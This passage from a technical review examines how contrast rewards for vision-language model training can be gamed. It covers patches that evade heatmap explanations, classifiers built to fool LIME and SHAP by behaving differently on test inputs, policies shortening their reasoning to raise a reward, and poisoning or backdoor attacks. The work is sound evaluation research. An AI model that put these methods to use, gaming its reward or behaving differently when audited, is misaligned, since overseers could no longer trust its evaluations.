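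Wang and colleagues tried a similar way of choosing the mask for PAPO. They used a separate image encoder, DINOv2, to mask the parts of the image that received the most attention, but random masks gave better results. Under this design, a patch that attracted DINOv2's attention would be masked consistently, but it would have to affect DINOv2 rather than the model being trained.

Some patches evade detection by the tools that researchers use to find what influenced an output. Subramanya and colleagues tested this with Grad-CAM, which draws a heatmap of the regions that support a classifier's answer. The attacker could change only the patch, so the patch had to be the cause of any new answer. Ordinary patches were easy to find on the heatmap. Subramanya and colleagues then optimised patches to change the answer while keeping the heatmap values inside the patch low. A uniform heatmap would have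 8.2% of its total inside the patch.

| Classifier | Ordinary patch: success | Ordinary patch: share of heatmap | Hidden patch: success | Hidden patch: share of heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 99.98% | 76.3% | 77.9% | 6.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 100% | 61.9% | 90.3% | 8.2% |
| DenseNet-121 | 99.9% | 71.3% | 93.6% | 5.3% |

Trying to direct the heatmap to the opposite corner was less successful. The heatmap's share in that corner rose from 1.7% to 7.6%, still slightly below the corner's share of the area.

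Subramanya and colleagues also tested the hidden patches with a method closer to a contrast reward, which slides a small black box over the image and records how much the score for the answer falls. On a classifier trained to produce more accurate heatmaps, an ordinary patch accounted for 80% of the heatmap and a hidden patch for 32%. The hidden patch's share of the heatmap was still almost four times its share of the image area, so this method was harder to fool than Grad-CAM. But they optimised the patch only against Grad-CAM, and an attacker who targeted this method directly might do better.

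If a patch could avoid a vision-language model's attention in the same way, ViDeR might black out the object and leave the patch visible. The answer the patch induces would then stay likely and get little bonus, though it could still earn the reward for agreement. An attacker who wanted ViDeR to reinforce that answer would prefer a patch that attracts attention.

It is unclear how well the heatmap results carry over to ViDeR, because Grad-CAM uses gradients in a classifier, while ViDeR adds up attention over a written response. Heatmaps also often concentrate on a few places, so a patch with less than its proportional share of the heatmap could still rank in the top 60% and be masked.

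Choosing the mask at random would prevent the patch from influencing it, with a modest loss of accuracy. When Zhang and colleagues replaced ViDeR's attention-based masks with random ones, average accuracy fell from 65.9% to 65.1% on one small model and from 62.6% to 61.1% on another. They measured this on ordinary images. A fragile patch could still produce a large contrast under a random mask.

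## Weaknesses in how the evidence is removed

The training program's own masking can let a policy game a contrast reward, even when the image contains no planted word or patch. A photograph with black squares over 60% of it looks different from an ordinary photograph. A policy that recognises such masked images could raise its reward by becoming less confident whenever it sees one, without getting any better at reading ordinary images.

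### Recognising the mask

Suppose two policies each assign probability 0.90 to the correct reading of a bar on an intact chart, which is 40. When part of the chart is blacked out, one policy reads whatever is still visible. The other spreads its probability evenly over ten numbers whenever the image contains black squares, even if the bar is still visible.

| | Reads what is left | Reacts to the mask |
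|---|---|---|
| Probability of "40", intact chart | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Probability of "40", bar hidden | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Probability of "40", bar visible but other parts hidden | 0.88 | 0.10 |
| Average s, if the mask hides the bar 60% of the time | 0.67 | 2.20 |

The policy that reacts to the mask earns more than three times as much reward as the other, although the two give identical answers on every ordinary image. Neither a correctness gate nor benchmark scores can distinguish them, because both check only the answers to original images.

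PAPO's optional penalty on the entropy of masked predictions would discourage this policy, since evenly spread predictions have high entropy. But a policy could avoid the penalty by confidently giving a wrong number whenever it sees a mask. If it gave "7" a probability of 0.99 and "40" a probability of 0.001, the entropy would be close to zero and s would be 6.80.

CED should resist mask detection better. If the policy loses 2.20 of support whichever region the program overwrites, the margin is zero and the gate stays at 0.50. The policy could raise the gate only by reacting more strongly to damage in the places where evidence boxes usually lie. This is conceivable, because people tend to centre photographs on objects, and the control regions have to avoid the box.

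### How blacked-out images confuse classifiers

Some models react to masks without being rewarded for it. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) removed small squares from photographs to test how image classifiers responded. When they blacked out random squares in a picture of a flatworm, ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, classified it as a crossword puzzle, and when they blacked out other squares, as a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. Across many photographs, its answers shifted towards a few classes, such as mazes, crossword puzzles and cartons.

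ResNet-50 changed its answers quickly even when Jain and colleagues removed the least relevant squares of an image first, so the loss of evidence can't fully explain the changes. Once they had covered a quarter of the image, its new answers were largely unrelated to the original one. Filling the squares with an average colour or random colours gave similar results. Blurring them reduced the problem, but a blurred square still reveals some of its content. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) nevertheless recommends blurring, along with inpainting. It also warns that a fixed colour doesn't necessarily remove information, because the model can use the pattern of the mask.

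Vision transformers are much less affected. They turn each square of the image into a separate vector, so a program can leave vectors out instead of painting over pixels. When this was done, a small transformer usually kept its original answer or chose a reasonable alternative. Painting the squares black disturbed it more than leaving out the vectors, but far less than it disturbed ResNet-50. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) reports the same difference between the two kinds of network.

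Many vision-language models encode images with transformers, so their bias before training is probably modest. VIGIL, which blocks attention to the image, and PGPO, which compares predictions with and without visual input, avoid black squares. A policy could presumably still detect that it has no image.

The bias complicates a result from *Thinking with Deltas*. Gao and colleagues found that hiding part of the image lowered a seven-billion-parameter model's scores by an average of 20.9% on medical tasks and 15.4% on general ones, much more than adding noise did. They conclude that the model's reasoning depends heavily on specific parts of the image. This is plausible, but some of the drop could have occurred because the masked images look unfamiliar. The comparison with noise doesn't rule this out, because noise can leave the content readable.

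Training can also remove the bias. When Jain and colleagues retrained ResNet-50 with half of the squares blacked out, it became much more stable under masking. But that training rewarded the model for naming the object correctly in the damaged image, which encouraged it to use whatever remained. A contrast reward encourages the opposite, because it is higher when the original answer becomes less likely on the damaged image.

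### Classifiers built to fool a removal test

In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) built classifiers designed to behave one way on real data and another way on altered data. LIME and SHAP explain a single prediction by altering the input many times, recording how the output changes, and estimating from this how much each feature mattered.

The deceptive classifier has three parts. A biased model f makes the real decisions. A harmless-looking model ψ answers when someone is testing the system. A detector decides which of them to use:

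e(x) = f(x) if x looks like real data, and ψ(x) otherwise

In one experiment, f labelled criminal defendants as high or low risk purely by race, while ψ used an invented feature unrelated to race. Slack and colleagues trained the detector, a standard random forest, on real records and altered copies of them. They built one version to fool LIME and another to fool SHAP.

| Data | Irrelevant feature ranked first by LIME | Irrelevant feature ranked first by SHAP | Agreement with f on real records, SHAP version |
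|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal defendants | 100% | 84% | 91% |
| Crime in US communities | 100% | 100% | 75% |
| German credit applicants | 91% | 85% | 80% |

The version built to fool LIME agreed with f on every real record, so it hid the bias without changing any decisions. The SHAP version matched f less closely because its detector sometimes mistook real records for altered ones. For the credit applicants, f used gender, and ψ used an existing feature of the loan instead of an invented one.

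The attack on LIME worked well once the detector's F1 score, which combines false alarms and misses, exceeded 0.8. The attack on SHAP began to work at about 0.45, but hid the bias completely only when the detector was very accurate. Black squares are probably easier to recognise than altered records, so a large neural network should have little difficulty recognising them. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against these attacks.

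Contrast rewards share this problem because a removal test measures behaviour on altered inputs, which can differ from behaviour on real ones if the model can tell them apart. Under CED, a policy similar to the deceptive classifier could diagnose intact scans from the hospital's watermark but lose confidence whenever the program overwrites the diseased tissue. It would then earn a high margin for evidence it doesn't normally use.

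The experiments don't show that a policy would develop such behaviour by itself. Slack and colleagues designed both behaviours, trained the detector and knew which test they wanted to fool. Classifiers they built to fool LIME didn't work against SHAP. They also wanted to hide a dependence, whereas a policy trained on a contrast reward gains from appearing to have one. A policy could develop such behaviour without anyone intending it, but something in the training would have to push it in that direction.

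### Which rewards push the policy this way

The strength of that push depends on how the contrast enters training. As described earlier, PAPO and CPPO adjust the model directly to increase the contrast. For the basic score s, this changes the model's parameters in the direction

∇s = ∇ log p(y | I, q) − ∇ log p(y | A(I), q)

where ∇ gives the change in parameters that raises a quantity fastest. The second part lowers the answer's probability on the altered image. A general reaction to black squares would achieve that.

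CED and ViDeR instead attach a fixed reward to a finished response, so the update is

(standardised reward) × ∇ log p(y | I, q)

This update doesn't directly change how the policy behaves on altered images, but that behaviour could still shift because the same parameters process both original and altered images. Training could also favour responses containing words that become less likely when the image is damaged in almost any way. But learning to detect masks looks considerably harder here than in PAPO or CPPO.

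CPPO is partly protected because some of its content-removing images are crops, which can look like ordinary photographs and so would be harder for a policy to recognise as altered. The mild changes it rewards the policy for ignoring, such as blur and rotation, offer less protection because the policy can easily distinguish them from a mask covering 80% of the image.

### How much of the image to hide

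Wang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with PAPO using masks of different sizes. They separated benchmarks that clearly require the image from more general ones:

| Share of image masked | General benchmarks (%) | Vision-dependent benchmarks (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No contrast (GRPO) | 51.89 | 42.97 | 47.92 |
| 60% | 52.53 | 45.17 | 49.26 |
| 80% | 52.57 | 44.24 | 48.87 |
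| 100% | 52.13 | 43.98 | 48.51 |

A completely black image still helped, but it produced less than half the overall gain of a 60% mask. Wang and colleagues explain that using a black image encourages the policy to attend to the image regardless of its content. It also made the training collapse described in the next section more likely.

The explanation makes sense, since a policy can tell any photograph from a black rectangle without understanding the photograph. But a policy can also recognise a 60% mask by its black squares, so partial masks may work better for another reason, such as testing finer details while leaving the general scene visible. The differences between the masks are also small, so I would want to see repeated runs before relying on them.

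Wang and colleagues tested whether trained PAPO models pay too much attention to irrelevant images by attaching pictures of random noise to text-only questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. The smaller PAPO model scored 40.7%, compared with 39.3% for GRPO, and the larger one scored 50.6%, compared with 50.8%. The models therefore had not become easily distracted by meaningless images. The test doesn't show how they react to masks, because the images had no masked regions and weren't needed to answer the questions.

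Choosing the masked squares by their importance worked less well than choosing them at random. Wang and colleagues offer two explanations that seem to conflict. One is that hiding whole objects makes the policy attend to all objects indiscriminately, and the other is that it makes the policy concentrate too much on a central region. Their measurements of how evenly attention was spread barely differed between the two kinds of mask. On geometry problems, for example, the larger model scored 0.946 after random masking and 0.940 after object-based masking, where 1 means perfectly even attention.

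### What to put in the gap

Zhang and colleagues compared several ways of altering the image in ViDeR. For each, they trained two small models on the resulting reward and measured average accuracy on eight benchmarks. They also report results for a reward based only on agreement between responses.

| Alteration | Qwen3.5-0.8B (%) | InternVL3-1B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None, agreement only | 64.25 | 58.97 |
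| Gaussian noise over the whole image | 63.47 | 60.73 |
| Black image | 64.38 | 61.45 |
| Random black regions | 65.06 | 61.07 |
| Black regions chosen by attention | 65.88 | 62.63 |

Gaussian noise was the worst alteration for both models. With Qwen3.5-0.8B, it was worse than using no contrast, and accuracy on the MME benchmark fell from 74.4% before training to 69.0% after. Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise changes the policy's probabilities in ways unrelated to the evidence. Wang and colleagues reject noise because the content often stays recognisable even when the noise is strong. Both problems would make the contrast less informative.

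Blacking out random regions of the image worked better than using an entirely black image with one model and worse with the other, so the experiment doesn't establish which method is better. When Zhang and colleagues varied how much of the image they hid, hiding 60% worked best for both models, as it did in PAPO. Hiding 40% or 80% gave results within about 1.5% of the best.

*Evidence-RL* compares overwriting a region inside the model with zeros, with random noise, and with the average of neighbouring vectors. It reports how well each method separates evidence from other regions as an AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The average scored 0.669, zeros 0.641 and noise 0.629, all far from perfect. Noise ranked above zeros, at 0.627 to 0.622, under one of the paper's two measures of the change that overwriting causes.

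*Evidence-RL* explains the advantage of averaging by splitting a region's vectors h into two parts:

h = b + e

Here e is the evidence for the answer and b is everything that fits the surrounding context. An ideal removal would delete e and leave b alone. If J describes how strongly the answer's score responds to small changes in the vectors, the score changes by approximately

- average of neighbours: J(δ − e)
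- zeros: −J(b + e)
- noise: J(ξ − e)

where δ is the difference between the neighbours' average and b, and ξ is the noise. Every expression contains the desired effect, −Je. Averaging adds an unwanted effect Jδ, which should be small if the neighbours resemble the region's context. Zeros add −Jb by deleting the context too, and noise adds the random effect Jξ.

The noise formula assumes that the noise is added to b. But *Evidence-RL* describes its noise as centred on zero, which would delete b as well as e and change the score by J(ξ − b − e). Noise would then have both problems, which fits its last place in the average ranking better than the published formula does.

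The derivation also assumes small changes, but overwriting a whole region can be a large change. More importantly, J can change as the model trains. Averaging gives every vector in the region the same value, which is an unusual pattern. If training made the model more sensitive to that pattern, Jδ could grow even though δ stayed the same.

### Tests of whether the region matters

CED's other diagnostics test whether its score depends on the evidence or merely on a region being removed. On 500 counting questions, removing the evidence region lowered the answer's log-probability by 2.57 on average, and removing a control region of the same size lowered it by 0.64. A drop of 0.64 leaves an answer with only 53% of its original probability, which is a considerable effect for removing a supposedly irrelevant region. CED subtracts this effect, but PAPO has no comparable correction.

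A stronger check is to replace the evidence box with a random object's box. This cut the average margin almost to zero and lowered the share of cases in which the chosen region mattered more than random ones from 64% to 49%, about chance level. If the model reacted mainly to a hole of a certain size, or to the loss of any object, the random boxes should have kept much of the margin. In a related test on a model before training, removing the evidence region gave a signal of 1.53, compared with 0.52 for a shifted region, 0.32 for an object of the wrong category and 0.57 for a random region.

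*Evidence-RL* also repeats the comparison on blank images, which shows that the signal depends on real image content. For counting questions, the share of cases where the evidence region mattered more than the controls fell from 63% to 40%, and the average difference in lost support fell from 1.93 to −0.11. For questions about whether an object is present, the share fell from 55% to 45% and the difference from 0.78 to 0.07.

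However, the blank images are weaker evidence against mask detection. Overwriting part of a blank image with the average of its surroundings changes almost nothing, so the model has hardly any mask to detect. The test would give the same result whether or not the model reacts to overwritten regions in ordinary photographs.

Ye and colleagues, who introduced PGPO, found that removing the whole image from Qwen2.5-VL-3B's input changed its predictions more for words that an annotating model judged impossible to infer without the image. In captions, it also changed predictions more for words naming objects that were really there than for words naming invented ones. These differences are some evidence that the contrast carries information about content in that model, because a uniform loss of confidence would not produce them.

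### Frozen models and trained ones

Together, these tests make mask detection an unlikely explanation for most of CED's score before training. They provide much less evidence about what happens once training starts, because researchers ran most of them on frozen models that had never received the reward. The policy in the chart example would also pass such tests before it learned to react to black squares.

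One CED test did use a finished policy. *Evidence-RL* moved and resized the evidence boxes for 41 counting questions. The margin fell as the overlap with the original box decreased, from 0.50 for the closest boxes to 0.22 for the most distant, compared with 0.15 for a random region. But the original box gave only 0.39, less than the 0.53 for a box moved by 20% of the image's shorter side. With so few questions, much of this variation could be chance. The policy also came from the variant of CED that scores the whole reasoning, not the default one.

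ViDeR compared the rewards by training on each one, but it measured only accuracy on intact images, where a policy that detects masks can perform normally. It also trained for only two passes over 20 questions, which left little time to learn a new reaction to black regions. PAPO trains for much longer, and its objective acts directly on masked predictions, so mask detection seems most likely to develop in its policies. None of the tests of PAPO described above measures how a trained policy responds when a mask covers only irrelevant parts of the image.

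*VisualFLIP* (2026) sketches a reward that masks only the region needed for the answer and sums the divergence over the whole response. The reward's safeguards limit how much the policy can inflate its score with unrelated words, but the paper acknowledges that much longer training could still allow this.

The cement truck example is one hint that training with CED changes how a policy handles missing evidence. The policy that declined to answer from a blank image may have learned to check for evidence and report when there is none, or it may have learned to give low confidence to featureless images. Either would produce the same reply to a blank image, but only the second would make the policy less confident about a clearly visible object because another part of the image was blank.

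## What policies trained on these rewards have been seen to exploit

Some policies filled their responses with irrelevant words or endless repetition, and one cut its reasoning down to almost nothing. These failures are easier to see than mask detection would be, because they appear in the text the policies write. Nobody has yet reported a policy that learned to detect masks.

### PAPO's collapse

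Wang and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter model with PAPO at four different weights for the divergence term:

| Weight of the divergence | General benchmarks (%) | Vision-dependent benchmarks (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (GRPO) | 51.89 | 42.97 | 47.92 |
| 0.005 | 52.40 | 43.73 | 48.55 |
| 0.01 | 52.53 | 45.17 | 49.26 |
| 0.02 | 53.39 | 45.57 | 49.92 |
| 0.04 | 31.24 | 38.31 | 34.38 |

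Accuracy rose steadily up to a weight of 0.02, but doubling that weight ruined the model. The safe range also depends on the model. A weight of 0.02 gave the smaller model its best result but made a seven-billion-parameter model collapse, while 0.01 was safe for both. Masking the whole image instead of 60% of it made the collapse happen sooner.

The collapsed larger model often began a response with something relevant and then drifted into unrelated words and numbers. To measure this, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini rate from 0 to 10 how well responses to Geometry3K problems addressed the question, whether or not the answer was right. The collapsed model's average rating was about 18% below that of a model trained with GRPO. Wang and colleagues also calculated the divergence for each token separately, and it varied about 8.4 times as much in the collapsed model.

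Reported warning signs include a falling correctness reward, policy predictions that become more spread out on both intact and masked images, and a growing share of tokens that reach GRPO's upper limit on the size of each update.

### Is "hacking" the right word?

Wang and colleagues describe this failure as hacking of the divergence term, and argue that the policy learned to exploit it by writing unpredictable text. But they also report that the divergence and the correctness reward both drop sharply during the collapse. If both fall, the policy isn't gaining reward from either, so the failure doesn't meet even the looser definition of reward hacking.

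The drop could reflect a sign convention. Training code usually minimises a loss, so a term that training should increase enters with a minus sign. The caption of the relevant graph describes a falling "Implicit Perception Loss", the paper's name for the divergence term. If the graph shows the loss as the code minimises it, the divergence was rising, and "hacking" would be accurate even under the stricter definition. However, the main text states that the divergence itself decreases. Another possibility is that the policy first raised the divergence and then became unstable.

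PAPO's formula itself gives a reason to expect instability. For a word the policy has written, the term pushes the probabilities with the original and masked images further apart, in whichever direction they already differ, so a small accidental difference can grow. With the ratio as printed, the push also strengthens as the ratio widens, so each step makes the next one stronger. This would fit the large variation between tokens, although it doesn't prove that the average divergence increased.

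Training can also collapse without any input contrast. Wang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model with plain DAPO, and it collapsed late in training and averaged 55.0%. An entropy penalty delayed the collapse and raised the average to 62.3%, while the DAPO version of PAPO reached 63.2%. Adding a similar stabiliser to the baseline therefore removes most of PAPO's apparent eight-point advantage over DAPO.

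The divergence term still seems to have caused the collapses under GRPO, because the same model was stable without the term and with the term at half its weight. Until the sign of that graph is clear, "collapse" describes the evidence better than "hacking".

### What stopped the collapse

Wang and colleagues tried four remedies on the larger model with a weight of 0.02. For comparison, GRPO alone averaged 58.78%.

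| Added to PAPO | Effect on the collapse | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model | Prevented it | 60.42 |
| Penalty on entropy with the original image | Prevented it | 61.12 |
| Penalty on entropy with the masked image | Only delayed it | not reported |
| Both entropy penalties | Prevented it | 61.66 |

In this comparison, penalizing vague predictions on masked images was the least effective single remedy. It should have been the most effective if the policy had collapsed mainly by detecting the black squares and becoming vague. The collapse therefore seems to have come at least partly from how the policy handled ordinary images, although the penalty would not have affected a policy that gave confident wrong answers to masked images.

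Using both entropy penalties together did not prevent a collapse in a run with a weight of 0.04. When Wang and colleagues removed the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, even a weight of 0.02 caused a collapse despite both entropy penalties.

Setting the strength of the penalties to 0.05 gave the best result, but at 0.01 the model collapsed late in training. The collapse didn't show in the model's average score of 59.35%, which was slightly higher than GRPO's. The model did worse than GRPO on seven of the nine benchmarks, but made up for this mainly on a counting test, where it scored 92.5% and GRPO scored 73.9%.

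At a weight of 0.04, the smaller model lost 21 points on general benchmarks but only 5 on vision-dependent ones. Counting may also explain this difference, since the counting test is one of the vision-dependent benchmarks.

### PAPO on a newer model

A different research group got worse results with PAPO. *Evidence-RL* used it to train Qwen3.5-9B on the same 15,314 examples and for the same 2,000 steps as its own method, CED. A quarter of the trained model's outputs contained repeated segments, and 58% reached the 24,000-token limit.

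| Benchmark | Correctness reward only (%) | PAPO (%) |
|---|---|---|
| CountBench | 89.90 | 86.87 |
| SpatialEval | 40.45 | 8.59 |
| HallusionBench | 57.93 | 58.46 |
| VLMsAreBlind | 72.90 | 69.96 |
| FREAK | 18.73 | 19.40 |
| MathVista | 73.40 | 14.00 |
| MMBench | 79.44 | 44.87 |
| MMMU | 36.00 | 33.22 |
| ScienceQA | 82.24 | 34.24 |
| Average | 61.22 | 41.07 |

PAPO lowered the model's average by 21.4 points, from 62.46% before training. It did about as well as the correctness reward on all but four benchmarks, which account for almost all of the difference between the two. Responses that run out of tokens before reaching an answer presumably count as wrong, so the low scores may reflect endless reasoning more than worse perception.

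*Evidence-RL* attributes the loops to PAPO's divergence, but looping probably does little to increase that divergence. A repeated passage is easy to predict from its first copy, whatever the image shows, so repetition should lower the average contrast per token. The loops look more like a breakdown than a way to gain reward.

The training settings may be partly responsible for PAPO's failure on Qwen3.5-9B. *Evidence-RL* lists a learning rate ten times the one Wang and colleagues used, but no weight for PAPO's divergence or entropy penalties. If PAPO ran at that learning rate, with a weight suited to a smaller model, a collapse would not be surprising. *Evidence-RL* also tested a PAPO model based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which averaged 63.8%, against 61.2% for its untrained base. The failure is good evidence that PAPO is fragile outside its original settings, but it doesn't show that the method always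 fails on newer models.

### Reasoning cut to a few words

The clearest case of a policy exploiting a contrast reward comes from CED. The default version of CED scores only the final answer. *Evidence-RL* also trained Qwen3.5-9B with a version that averages evidence margins across the written reasoning.

| | Whole reasoning scored | Final answer scored |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward at the end of training | +0.259 | −0.009 |
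| Correct answers at the end of training | 43.4% | 34.2% |
| Average length of reasoning, counting questions | 3.6 tokens | 49.3 tokens |
| Average length of reasoning, HallusionBench | 3.8 tokens | 82.1 tokens |
| Average benchmark gain over the untrained model | 10.60 points | 11.34 points |

When asked how many beds an image showed, the policy trained on whole reasoning wrote "The beds" and then answered 2. The other policy described a loft bed with an upper bunk and a lower bed before answering 2.

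Averaging the margin over all the words explains why the policy's explanations get shorter. Suppose 3 words in a 49-word explanation name the relevant objects and have a margin of 0.9 each, and the other 46 have a margin of zero. The average is 0.055. If the policy writes only the three object words, the average rises to 0.9, although the policy uses the image no better than before. With CED's usual gate, it would then keep nearly 100% of the correctness score, up from 63%.

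The flaw is averaging the margins word by word. If the program instead summed the lost support across the response before calculating a single margin, words that didn't depend on any region would have no effect, because they would add nothing to the evidence-region and control losses that determine the margin.

It is less clear how much harm the shortening did. The average rewards in the table measure different stretches of text, so the gap between them is weak evidence. The policy with the short reasoning also got more training questions right. Its average benchmark gain was only 0.74 points smaller, but some individual benchmarks differed by much more, in both directions. It scored 7.4 points lower on MMMU, which has college-level questions, and 7.2 points higher on FREAK, which tests unusual visual details, such as a rickshaw with three tyres. Short reasoning may be enough to notice one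 detail but not to work out an answer that takes several steps.

This counts as reward hacking under the looser definition, because the policy raised its score by deleting neutral words. It doesn't meet the stricter definition, because the policy still did much better on the benchmarks than the untrained model. However, its reasoning became almost useless to a person checking how it reached its answer.

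Scoring only the answer seems to have removed this incentive. In a separate diagnostic, the correlation between reward and response length was −0.230 for CED and −0.226 for a correctness reward alone. The correlation between reward and the area of the removed region was only 0.08, so the policy didn't gain much from questions where the program removed a larger region.

### Rewards for naming what is in the image

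Rewards can also encourage the use of visual evidence by directly checking the evidence in a response. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied such rewards in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen3-VL models of four sizes to decide whether to answer or refuse a mix of safe and unsafe questions about images.

Their basic reward scored that decision and the response's word overlap with a reference answer. A second version added points for mentioning things in the image. Another model had listed what was visible in each training image, with an average of 19 items, and the training program searched the response for those words:

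evidence score = 1.5 · √(share of listed items mentioned)

The square root gives the most reward for the first few mentions. Naming one item out of 19 earns 23% of the maximum and naming five earns 51%, whether or not the response uses them. Another term penalised words that appeared in neither the list nor the reference answer.

A large model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then judged how often the trained policies' responses to 320 test questions amounted to reward hacking:

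| Model size (billion parameters) | Hacking rate without evidence score (%) | With keyword-based evidence score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25.5 | 27.7 |
| 4 | 16.6 | 20.0 |
| 8 | 14.5 | 17.2 |
| 32 | 11.9 | 14.1 |

For the smallest model, the increase is about seven responses, which could easily be chance. Chance is less likely because the increase appeared at all four sizes, though the models answered the same questions. In a setting that included questions on the border between safe and unsafe, the smallest model's rate rose more, from 30.6% to 36.7%.

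Yao and colleagues attribute the increase to policies that mention objects without using them. The judge's instructions define hacking mostly as unnecessary refusals, canned refusals and generic replies, so the judge didn't measure this behavior directly. The results show that the keyword score was associated with more responses that the judge counted as hacking, but not that the policies stuffed their answers with object names.

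On questions about charts, Yao and colleagues instead had a model judge whether the image supported the response's claims. Adding this judgement to the reward lowered the hacking rate from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that a visual-evidence reward helps only when the check is reliable. This is plausible, but the comparison changes the task along with the check, so it can't separate their effects. They used Qwen3-VL-235B both to judge responses during training and to assess the results, so some of the improvement could come from the policy learning what that judge scores highly.

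None of these rewards compares probabilities with and without the image, but PAPO and CPPO could have a similar weakness. They could reward a policy for naming irrelevant objects in the same way as for quoting the label on the mug.

### Rewarding any change of answer

A related mistake is to reward any change in the answer, whether or not it is an improvement. *Counterfactual Self-Evolving Agents for Evidence-Grounded Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an early attempt to do this with patient records. One model, the proposer, suggested hypothetical edits to a patient's record. A second model, whose weights were fixed, read the suggestion and reconsidered whether the real patient would survive. The proposer earned a reward whenever the second model changed its answer.

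With two possible answers,

change in accuracy = P(wrong answer corrected) − P(right answer overturned)

reward for changes = P(wrong answer corrected) + P(right answer overturned)

If the proposer's suggestions corrected ten answers in a hundred and made ten correct ones wrong, the reward would count all twenty changes as successes, but accuracy would stay the same. Han and colleagues report that the two effects cancelled out in their early attempt.

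Han and colleagues give two examples, both of patients who survived. In the first, a suggestion about the patient's blood pressure lowered the predicted risk of death from 64% to 15%, which corrected the answer. In the second, a similar suggestion raised the predicted risk from 3% to 59%, which overturned a correct answer. Both suggestions would have earned the reward. The examples are presented as illustrations, and Han and colleagues don't report how often each kind of change occurred.

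With a contrast reward, the training program alters the input and the policy can't choose the alteration. The proposer could choose it, which gave it much more freedom to find suggestions that swayed the other model. But its reward had the same flaw as PAPO's divergence, which rewards a change in the policy's predictions whether or not the original answer was right.

### Evidence of honest reporting and better perception

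Policies don't always misuse such schemes. In *Grounding the Score*, Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026) ask a policy to state, for each reasoning step, which fact in the image it relies on, or that it relies on none. A separate model extracts facts from the image. If those facts don't support the policy's claims, their method shrinks the scores of all the steps the policy marked as visual.

A policy can therefore earn more reward by not marking a step as visual, even when the step relies on the image. Suppose a step would normally score 0.8, but the extracted facts support the policy's claims poorly, with a reliability of 0.3. With the published settings, the step scores 0.10 if the policy marks it as visual and 0.8 if it doesn't.

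Wang, Guan and colleagues audited 415 solutions with 1,780 steps, written by InternVL2.5 models of three sizes. The policies failed to mark as visual 5.9% of the steps that plausibly needed the image. Of the steps they did mark as visual, the paper reports that 7.1% didn't need the image, but its own counts give 6.5%.

| Model size (billion parameters) | Visual steps left unmarked | Marked steps that didn't need the image |
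|---|---|---|
| 8 | 10.6% | 3.3% |
| 26 | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| 38 | 1.2% | 9.5% |

The right-hand column is calculated from the published counts. The paper interprets the decline in unmarked steps as a sign that larger models follow the instruction better. That may partly explain the decline, but the larger models also marked more steps that didn't need the image as visual, so some of their apparent honesty could come from marking almost every step as visual.

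The bigger limitation is that no policy in this study had trained on the score. The researchers only prompted the models to fill in the list, so the models had never been rewarded for hiding a visual step. The audit shows that they report fairly accurately without such training, but not whether they would continue to do so after thousands of training steps that rewarded omissions.

PAPO offers some counter-evidence from a policy trained on a contrast reward. Wang and colleagues took 60 questions that a GRPO model had got wrong because it misread the image, and gave them to a model trained with PAPO. It answered 41% correctly, still misread the image in 24%, and failed another 25% for other reasons. This suggests that a stable run can improve perception, but the GRPO model would probably also have got some of these questions right on a second attempt.

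### What the failures have in common

Only one of these cases combines a contrast reward with a policy that clearly found an easier way to earn it:

| Case | Contrast reward? | Did the policy find an easier way to earn the reward? | Effect on the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAPO, original experiments | Yes | Unclear, as the divergence reportedly fell | Large loss at the highest weight |
| PAPO on Qwen3.5-9B | Yes | No evidence of this | 21.4 points below the untrained model |
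| CED on whole reasoning | Yes | Yes, by dropping neutral words | 10.6 points above the untrained model |
| Keyword-based evidence score | No | Plausible, but not measured directly | Slightly more hacking |
| Reward for changed answers | No | Yes, by overturning right answers | Gains and losses cancelled out |

In all three contrast cases, the visible change was in what the policy wrote. None of the studies shows a policy coming to rely on a planted word, an adversarial patch or a spurious image feature. This is unsurprising, since a policy controls only its wording. Dropping a few connecting words is a small change to what it already writes and raises the reward immediately, while learning to rely on a watermark requires many training images that contain one.

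The absence of such cases is weak evidence that they don't occur, because nobody planted cues in these experiments or measured reliance on them. Researchers noticed the failures because responses became irrelevant, repetitive or very short. They would not have noticed a policy that had learned to copy answers from printed labels if it wrote fluent, relevant responses of normal length, which such a policy could do.

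## Whether a policy would learn to rely on adversarial features

The argument that a contrast reward would teach a policy to rely on adversarial or spurious features rests on five premises:

1. Misleading words, patches or spurious features occur in the training images.
2. Responses that rely on them earn more than responses that use the real evidence.
3. The policy's responses to the same question differ in how much they rely on the feature, so training can favour the ones that rely on it most.
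4. The correctness reward and the penalty for drifting from the starting model don't cancel the gain.
5. The same features turn up again when people use the trained model.

No published experiment seems to have tested all of these premises together on a contrast reward. There is evidence about each one, but much of it comes from other kinds of training.

### Who controls the training images

Ordinary training images contain words and spurious features, but an optimised patch would almost never appear in them by chance, so someone would have to plant it.

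A supplier of training data could do that. *Backdoors in RLVR* (2026) describes an attack on text-only models that learn from checkable answers. The attack uses 200 poisoned samples, whatever the dataset's size, to plant a backdoor, which is a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on. Two hundred images would be about 0.5% of ViRL39K. Training on human preferences may be harder to poison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) cites one study that had to poison at least 5% of the data and a later one that sometimes succeeded with 1%.

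Published attacks on vision-language models mostly seem to target imitation learning, where the model copies example responses. In *Poison Once, Control Anywhere* (2025), subtly altered images in the fine-tuning data made phone-operating agents carry out an attacker's chosen actions whenever a visual trigger appeared. *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) took over robot models by poisoning 1% of their demonstrations. Because clean demonstrations tended to outweigh the poisoned ones, the attack also needed an optimised trigger and a special training procedure, which someone who only supplied images couldn't impose.

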